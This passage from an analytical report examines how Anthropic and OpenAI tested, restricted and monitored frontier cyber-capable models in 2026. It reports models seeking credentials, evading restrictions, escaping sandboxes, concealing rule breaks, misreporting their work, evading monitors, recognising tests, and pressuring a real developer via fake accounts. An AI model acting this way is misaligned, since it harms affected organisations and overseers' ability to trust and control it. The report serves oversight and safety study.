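Anthropic's policy therefore did not require it to limit Mythos Preview, as the company wrote in the system card. The main reason for the limit was the model's skill at cyberattacks, and the policy has no threshold for cyber capability, an omission that Zvi found odd. Anthropic's caution counts in its favour, but it could have widened access the following week without breaking any commitment in the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but this does not oblige it to do so.

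### How much the frameworks reveal about practice

A framework shows what a company has promised, but checking whether it kept the promise usually takes information from inside the company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, obtained some of this information when it reviewed one part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* notes that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Anthropic had therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could become a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. This is thin evidence for a "very low" risk rating, and outsiders could not have judged it without the survey's details.

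METR also used a confidential document from Anthropic, its own measurements, and the impressions it formed while Opus 4.6 was publicly available. Reviewers of a partner-only model would have no public use to draw on and would depend more on what the developer chose to show them.

Employees are another possible check. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to share the complete risk reports with all staff who have regular internal clearance. In July it reduced this to at least 200 people, with a lightly redacted version for the rest, because some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not assess whether the results were safe.

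Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its definition of dangerous automated research in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. In May, Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons. Zvi expects developers to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about which models to release. If he is right, their judgement has mattered more than the exact wording of their frameworks, and outsiders have no written standard to check that judgement against.

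Publication rules have nonetheless led companies to disclose information they could have kept private. One example is Model 2, the stronger internal model in Anthropic's August report. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and evaluates but doesn't intend to release.

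The same report revealed that Anthropic's classifiers, which are supposed to block help with biological weapons, did not run on conversations between its models and contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the report. For most of those months the older, stricter policy was in force, and the February risk report listed real-time classifiers among the company's current protections. The public learned of the gap in August, about four months after it closed, because Anthropic chose to report it.

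## What tests found before restricted models reached partners

System cards are the main public record of what a developer found before handing over a model. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, its first for a model it was not making generally available. It wrote that it wanted to document the model and learn from it while preparing its next public models. The company applied the same standard to the alignment assessment as it does for a full public release. An appendix covers ordinary matters such as political bias and users in distress.

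Most of the results come from the final model with its safeguards on. Some of the slower tests of biological danger used an earlier copy without safeguards, saved partway through training. Anthropic compared the copies on automated tests and concluded that the earlier one was about as capable in the ways that mattered.

### Cyber and biological capability

In one cyber test, models had 250 attempts to turn crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview reliably identified which flaws were easiest to exploit and could use four of them to run its own code. Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

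Outside testers had an early version of the model attack simulated computer networks. It completed an attack on a simulated company's network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other frontier model had completed that attack. It failed on a simulation of the computers that run industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The simulated networks had no active defences and little security monitoring, so Anthropic drew conclusions only about attacks on small, weakly protected organisations. The scores are minimums because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on run length.

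Biology was harder to judge. Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, and none produced a plan without critical flaws. Experts in the field could consistently produce largely workable plans. Anthropic concluded that the model makes skilled people more effective but cannot replace the judgement needed to create a new kind of weapon.

Anthropic kept its biological weapons classifiers on for partners. But because so few people could use Mythos Preview, the company would rely on generally available models for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and for its tracking of real attackers. Its findings about attacks on those models may well apply to Mythos Preview, but nobody outside the partner group could try the attacks on it.

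### The 24-hour review before internal use

Anthropic previously let staff use a new model as soon as it had passed tests run during training. With Mythos Preview, it worried that a misaligned model could act against the company from inside its own systems. It therefore kept the first usable version out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, its coding assistant, for 24 hours, and let only a small group test it.

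Staff from the alignment, security and interpretability teams (the last of which studies models' internal activity) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In the largest, an automated auditor put the model into invented situations and looked for misbehaviour. The team repeated this while suppressing the internal activity that represents being tested, to see whether the model behaved differently when less aware of the test. They also replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents, and checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capability. Security specialists tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block.

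The team found no sign of consistent hidden goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It could also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more plausible that a model could plan something its overseers can't read. It sometimes misreported its own work, for example by claiming to have completed steps it hadn't or submitting proofs it knew were wrong.

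Anthropic later called the exercise a coarse check on the most acute risks. Its main weakness was that it did not test the model hard enough in long agentic tasks, which worried the company most. The automated auditor has trouble simulating very long working sessions convincingly, and the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need many sessions to see one. Keeping the test group small made the trial safer but gave the model less varied work than it would meet in normal use. The deadline also encouraged the team to concentrate on blatant failures. Anthropic said it would repeat the review for later models, after practising on earlier versions of them and with more tests inside the tools that staff use.

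### What appeared only after staff began using the model

Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour after the review, while monitoring its staff's use of the model. It counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. The model looked for passwords and other credentials it had not been given, worked around blocks on what it could change, published internal material by mistake, and shut down other researchers' jobs when asked to stop one. In a few cases it tried to hide that it had broken a rule. In a separate test, the model escaped from a sandbox when a simulated user asked it to, then posted details of the method on public websites without being asked.

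Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was using unacceptable means to complete its assigned task, and was not pursuing a goal of its own. The company changed the model's training several times in response and did not see the same severe behaviour in the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

A one-day review was unlikely to find these problems because they were rare. Anthropic's automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, testers need a number of responses equal to about three divided by its rate, which is 30,000 responses at a rate of 0.01% and 1.5 million at 0.0002%. This assumes that the test resembles the work in which the behaviour occurs.

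Some warning signs had appeared during training. In about 0.05% of training episodes the model tried to get past network restrictions to reach the internet, and in about 0.01% it succeeded, each time to take a shortcut on its task. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar cheating before it released the model to staff but did not know how it would carry over to real work.

Anthropic also shared some of these early versions with a few pilot partners, who reported no serious alignment incidents. Because the pilot was so small, this is only weak evidence that the partners' copies behaved better than the company's own.

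### How the best-aligned model could also be the riskiest

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but said the model probably also posed its greatest alignment risk so far. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on much more dangerous climbs.

The measurements support the first half of this. In tests of attempted misuse, the model cooperated less than half as often as Opus 4.6, and its unprompted deception also fell by more than half. But when outside testers started it partway through a task in which it already appeared to be sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. Early versions also behaved more aggressively than Opus 4.6 in a competitive business simulation run by Andon Labs, a testing company.

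The case for greater risk depends on what happens when the model does misbehave. A more capable model can do more damage, and it often works in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow. People also give it more permissions and check it less because it is usually reliable. If a model misbehaves half as often but each incident does four times as much damage, the expected harm doubles. (These figures are only an illustration, as Anthropic gave none for the size of the damage.)

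The argument applies especially to Glasswing partners because of the systems they maintain. Anthropic urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm. That advice was sensible, but the card's tests could not show whether partners would follow it.

### One model in two configurations

In June 2026 Anthropic began releasing its strongest model to partners and the public at once, using the same weights under two names. Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects. When one triggers, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that these safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, has some of them lifted.

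The joint system card appeared on 9 June, and Anthropic corrected it on 11 and 25 June. The last correction changed the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low", to match the detailed assessment. Anthropic tested the Mythos 5 configuration to measure what the underlying model could do and the Fable 5 configuration to measure what the public would experience.

| Subject | Configuration tested | Main result |
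|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Mythos 5 without safeguards | Could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but below the threshold for novel weapons in Anthropic's judgement |
| Cyber skill | Both | Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills such as exploit development; Fable 5 similar to Opus 4.8 |
| Strength of the cyber safeguards | Fable 5 | Extremely difficult to break, though not impossible |
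| Malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads | Mythos 5, with the results extended to Fable 5 | Best score so far on one outside benchmark |
| Alignment | Mainly Mythos 5, with some investigations of Fable 5 | About the same as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview |

Anthropic was much less sure about the biological threshold than it had been for earlier models. This uncertainty matters more for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, because Mythos 5 is the unprotected version and could help attackers more.

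Testing a model without safeguards gives a useful worst case for what it can do, but it doesn't measure exactly what partners receive, which is a version with only some protections lifted. The attacks on Fable 5's cyber classifiers also provide little evidence about Mythos 5. For partners, Anthropic relies more on choosing trustworthy organisations, and system card tests can't establish how well it chooses.

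The arrangement has a clear advantage over Mythos Preview: public use of Fable 5 can reveal faults in the weights it shares with Mythos 5. But this works poorly for cybersecurity and biology, the kind of work partners use Mythos 5 for. When a member of the public asks for help attacking a network, for example, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, so the exchange doesn't show how the newer model would have behaved.

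Because of the public release, Anthropic also widened the risk assessment in the card to cover how the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that misalignment was less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through its own internal use, but that such harm from customers' use, if it began, was only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

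### Tests that reached real systems

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard for them at the time, and the cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

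Nine in 43 is about 21%, but with so few runs, the true rate for this test could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The rate would probably be much lower in everyday work. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the June card, which gave the impression that the alignment risk was very low. UK AISI published its account on 4 August, eight weeks after the launch, so partners who relied on the card when they first got Mythos 5 could not have read about the incident in it.

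Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four further cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 of its own transcripts. It then found the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million. It found no other case of similar or worse severity.

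That search was possible because Anthropic had kept the transcripts and could read them, which it can't do with the Pentagon's.

The incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the card for Mythos 5.1 in September. Most of the incidents were accidental, and the company learned something from them that its planned tests had not shown.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports a similar incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without human direction. Both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have evidence that a model can do harm before it reaches customers. These incidents can't be used to compare the two companies' restricted models, because the tests, permissions and mistakes all differed.

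### Mythos 5.2 and the weakened sandbox

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, again alongside a public version built on the same model. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Mythos 5.2 is a stronger cyber model than its predecessors. In a test with 1,829 publicly known software flaws, it rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, also reported that the public version blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. More of the public's work in sensitive fields now reaches the newest model, which slightly reduces the blind spot.

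Results in biology improved too, though not enough for Anthropic to change its conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from a trial in which teams had 16 hours to work on demanding science problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams' results would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but he wanted Anthropic to explain what score would have crossed it.

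The most striking improvement was in how the model behaved when it could escape a sandbox. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2, which partners got in November, used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Pogorelec. Mythos 5, which they got in June, did so in 39%, and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether models leave a sandbox. The model gets a routine task in a sandbox with a weakness, and something outside would help it finish. Researchers record whether it reaches outside and, if it does, whether it then does something misaligned. Recent Claude models were far less likely than earlier ones to do something misaligned after reaching outside, but they still reached outside in between a fifth and a third of cases.

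Simple measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. The measures were telling the model what the sandbox was for and what rules applied, checking its actions before they ran, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. Anthropic can build these into its own products, but a partner or agency that builds its own tools around the model has to add them itself.

### Models that recognise tests

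All of these results rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in real work. If a model can tell when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, good results may show only that it behaves well when it thinks someone is watching. A model may mention its suspicion in its written reasoning, or the suspicion may be detectable only in its internal activity.

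| Model | Tester | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | The model privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Internal awareness of a test affected a choice the model made | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2, before release | UK AISI | The model considered that it might be in an alignment test | 96% |

These percentages don't form a trend, because each comes from a different test with a different standard, but even the lowest is high enough to matter. Anthropic argued that at 29% it still had a reasonably complete picture of Mythos Preview's behavior, since most test sessions showed no sign of suspicion and it had other evidence. That argument is much weaker for the version of Mythos 5.2 in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), where sessions without suspicion were rare.

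Earlier models scored below 43% on the same measure, with Opus 5.5 at 36%, Mythos 5.1 at 35% and Opus 5 at 32%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong writer cheema (2026), quotes these figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. One AI system examined the model's internal activity, and another scored each session from 1 to 10. The percentages are the share of sessions that scored at least 6, which meant that evaluation awareness was linked to a concrete choice or action.

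cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This is a fair criticism. A model that notices a test and asks a sensible question about it would count towards the 43%, and so would one that notices and hides a plan. Anthropic could learn more by suppressing the awareness and running the same sessions again, as it did in the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, and publishing the difference for each kind of misbehaviour.

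Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test might come from better training and some from Mythos 5.2 getting better at recognising tests. Its outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their tests after the August incident, but XenoSpectrum reported that they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the evaluation. Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

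A model that mistakes real use for a test can also do harm. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models had been told that nothing around them was real. A model that often suspects a test might treat a partner's live system as a simulation and take risks with it. Training a model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested would deal with both this mistake and the opposite one. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published constitution, which describes how the company wants the model to behave.

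OpenAI has the same problem. It says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, so as well as testing them, it monitors them during training and internal use and has other AI agents look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic uses a similar mix of methods. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released to the public in September, performed better than earlier models but was also better at avoiding monitoring. Because Astra is a public model, that finding doesn't show how the two companies' restricted models compare. An outside tester would need to run the same test on both, in the configurations that partners receive.

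Monitoring real use, the obvious alternative when tests become less reliable, is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Monitors often read an agent's written reasoning, and Anthropic had already found that Mythos 5's reasoning was denser, more full of jargon and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. A customer that doesn't share its logs with the developer must interpret that reasoning on its own.

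## What happened when early testers and large customers got access

Developers were letting outsiders try unreleased models years before Mythos Preview. In 2022 OpenAI gave specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks early versions of GPT-4 to learn about the dangers before the public launch in March 2023. OpenAI described this testing in the model's system card, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) called unusually explicit. Most researchers who posted about their own experiments with ChatGPT had access only to a public version with safety features in place.

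Microsoft ran a very different kind of trial in late 2022, when it tested an AI chatbot for Bing in India. Futurism reported that by late November, more than two months before the Western launch, some users there were complaining on a Microsoft forum about the chatbot's behaviour. In February 2023 the new Bing told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) linked this exchange to the earlier complaints. According to Semafor, Microsoft did not at first disclose the Indian trial or what it had learned there.

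People who worked at OpenAI and Microsoft disagree about which model Microsoft used. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that some OpenAI employees believed it was an unreleased version of GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that was supposed to review new models for major risks. He also said that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch once it learned of the trial. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this at the time, saying in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model, and that a predecessor to the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

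Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies set up the board's review process in 2021 and used it for GPT-4, but that does not show the review came before the trial. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it. CryptoRank reported that she did not think this model posed a major risk, but wanted safety processes that companies reliably follow. The account had previously rested on what Kokotajlo had heard from others, and her sworn testimony makes it more credible. Whichever model was in the trial, early users reported strange behaviour and Microsoft still launched a chatbot with similar problems.

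A case like this can show that something went wrong, and sometimes why, but not how often such failures happen, because nobody outside the companies knows how many trials went well or how many failures stayed private. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cyber-testing incidents in July 2026, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly advised clients that two disclosures in nine days showed the risk was real but did not establish an industry pattern.

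### Project Glasswing: partners and terms

Much more is public about Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up to give defenders of important software a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

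Partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, according to *Project Glasswing*, an outside summary of the model's system card. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and another $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It set the price at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens the model produces. Partners could get the model from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were also partners.

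On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, which would bring the total to around 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the first group had few organisations from fields such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on, and Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on that code could be catastrophic.

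Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. This partly addresses the complaint on LessWrong that Anthropic chose partners for their importance rather than their security. But the announcement does not list the requirements, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. At that scale, Anthropic would lose much of the advantage of having a small number of customers it knows well.

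### What partners found

By 22 May the roughly 50 original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the first weeks. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

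Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Part of the increase may reflect extra effort, since a company with a new tool tends to look harder. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

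Outsiders can't check most of these results. Software companies normally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or around 45 days after a repair becomes available, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic therefore published totals and a few examples, and promised much more detail once repairs were widespread. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it gets weaker with time, and the 90 days from the May update ended in August. Companies also face less outside pressure to publish flaws they find in their own products. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that flaws Microsoft or Cisco repair quietly never appear in Anthropic's public count.

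The totals have some indirect support. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many repairs as usual into one release, and Microsoft said its own numbers would keep growing. Partners would have little reason to issue repairs for flaws that did not exist. However, Anthropic's May and June updates include no figures for misuse by partners' staff or misaligned actions by the model. The updates are evidence that the model was useful, but they contain very little evidence about whether it stayed within its permissions.

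### What outsiders could check in open-source software

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May the model had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's staff, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. One of the real flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website.

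Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, of which they had fixed 75. Some maintainers, often volunteers, asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. By November the gap between reported and fixed flaws was much wider.

| Anthropic's open-source scanning, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
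| Possible flaws the model found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws for which maintainers had published a repair | 629 |
| Flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger | 217 |

*Figures from Anthropic's dashboard and ledger, as given by Cornelißen.*

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, a rate of about 0.6%, and calls the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen thinks this is too harsh, because the dashboard counts 629 repairs. That is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that maintainers had heard about. The 12% figure is a fairer measure of how maintainers responded, though most of the flaws they knew about still had no published repair. VulnCheck's figure instead reflects the problem that the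 model finds flaws far faster than people can check and report them.

VulnCheck also counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, about 0.5% of all entries published in 2026. Attackers had used only two of these flaws, which VulnCheck took as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But a programme that repairs flaws before attackers find them should also result in few being used, so the low count is weak evidence either way.

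Anthropic's headline accuracy of 94.2% covers only the findings that outside firms checked, about 17% of the total. It counts a finding as valid even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer decided not to fix it. VulnCheck reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. In October the maintainers stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because they were receiving so many reports from all sources.

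Both critics have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted service that looks for them. But their figures come mostly from Anthropic's published records, and Anthropic agrees that checking and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck.

Companies that scan their own code have an easier time. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix over 2,100 flaws through an Anthropic security product. This somewhat supports the suspicion that withholding the best model gave partners less of a head start than one would expect from the number of discoveries. Anthropic replies that public models miss the most sophisticated flaws and are worse at exploiting the ones they find.

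### OpenAI's tiers for security work

OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026 and varied what the model would do depending on the user. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security workers fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) sets out three levels of access.

| Level | Who it is for | What changes |
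|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, mainly defenders of critical infrastructure | The fewest refusals, with stronger identity checks and account controls |

OpenAI illustrated the differences with a published software flaw. The ordinary model refused to build a working demonstration of an attack, and the model at the middle access level built one for use in a test environment. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would then try the attack against a live system. Security companies do this legitimately when a client hires them to look for weaknesses, but a criminal could make the same request. OpenAI wrote that it would continue to block activities such as stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's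 systems. To enforce the last restriction, OpenAI has to know who owns the target, which may not be clear from the request.

For approved users, identity checks therefore replace many of the refusals that the public would meet. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their security skills and the defensive work they plan to do, and approval is not automatic. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a login. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems had such protection. OpenAI has since renamed the programme Daybreak Access, with tiers called Blue and Red. It lists hardware security keys and identity verification among the things that individuals should check.

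OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable, and did not expect it to do better on every cyber test. OpenAI could therefore learn a good deal about GPT-5.5-Cyber's capabilities from public use of GPT-5.5, whereas Mythos Preview's capabilities could not be judged as well from public use of another model. Public use of GPT-5.5 was weaker evidence of how GPT-5.5-Cyber behaved when it refused less.

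Restricting permissions instead of the whole model also has a drawback, because anyone who gets past the public version's safeguards has nearly the full capability. With Mythos Preview, an outsider first had to get access to the model. Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in June, when it released one model as Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for partners. In both programmes the developer decided whom to trust, although OpenAI later introduced GPT-5.6 through partners that the government had approved.

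### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group outside the vetted partners had been using Mythos Preview without permission through a third-party vendor's environment. The group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Fortune (2026) relayed Bloomberg's finding that the group had used the model continuously and still had access, so the unauthorised use lasted at least two weeks.

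The Next Web reported that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. It initially found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the problem from journalists rather than from its own monitoring. If so, the company was not watching closely enough for unusual use of a model that few people were supposed to have access to. The case also shows that a list of partners understates how many people can reach a restricted model, because contractors and vendors may have access too. This breach became public because the people responsible chose to show it to a reporter. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service would have had good reason to keep it secret, so the case doesn't show how common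 such breaches are.

### Why Anthropic began keeping customers' data

A developer needs records of use to detect an intruder, but many large customers had negotiated contracts that prevented it from keeping any. Under zero data retention, the developer does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can compare it with earlier ones.

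Some misuse is visible only as a pattern across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, or divide a spying operation into small tasks that each look harmless. Stolen accounts are also easier to spot when the developer knows how the real owner normally behaves. For these reasons, Anthropic decided to keep prompts and answers for 30 days for its strongest models, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026.

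Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, since Anthropic already kept their conversations.

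The retention rule was an abrupt change for businesses with zero-retention agreements. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned them that it overrode those agreements for any traffic to the new models and that they could not opt out. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic admitted that the policy carried "real costs for us with customers" but defended it as a way to study and stop attempts to get around its safeguards. This safety explanation is more believable because the company had something to lose by adopting the rule.

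### What customers objected to and what Anthropic changed

Customers generally accepted that stored data helps catch misuse, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Their objections were mostly about who would hold the data and could read it. A bank that lets another company store sensitive records may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and audit the new supplier. Rules in some industries also restrict who may see privileged legal documents, confidential financial information or reports on drug safety. These customers wanted their own trained staff to review anything suspicious. Some were also unsure whether Anthropic's automated monitoring would satisfy their regulators.

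Anthropic conceded much of this when it introduced Fable 5.1 at the end of August. Its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems would look for signs of serious misuse across a rolling window of traffic and send any warnings to the customer, without any Anthropic employee having to read the traffic.

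This arrangement should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen an employee's login, and its security team can investigate faster than Anthropic could. The arrangement is weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the warning may go to the people who ordered the misuse. It could also hide faults in the model from Anthropic. If Claude exceeds its permissions inside a company, that company may fix the damage and tell nobody, and Anthropic would lose a case it could have used in training. Anthropic also couldn't easily repeat the search of stored transcripts that uncovered the fourth of its cyber-testing incidents.

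Until the new system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use the Fable models with no data retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the concession followed pushback from businesses. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers the exemption only for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The partner-only Mythos models remain under the 30-day rule, despite CX Today's headline.

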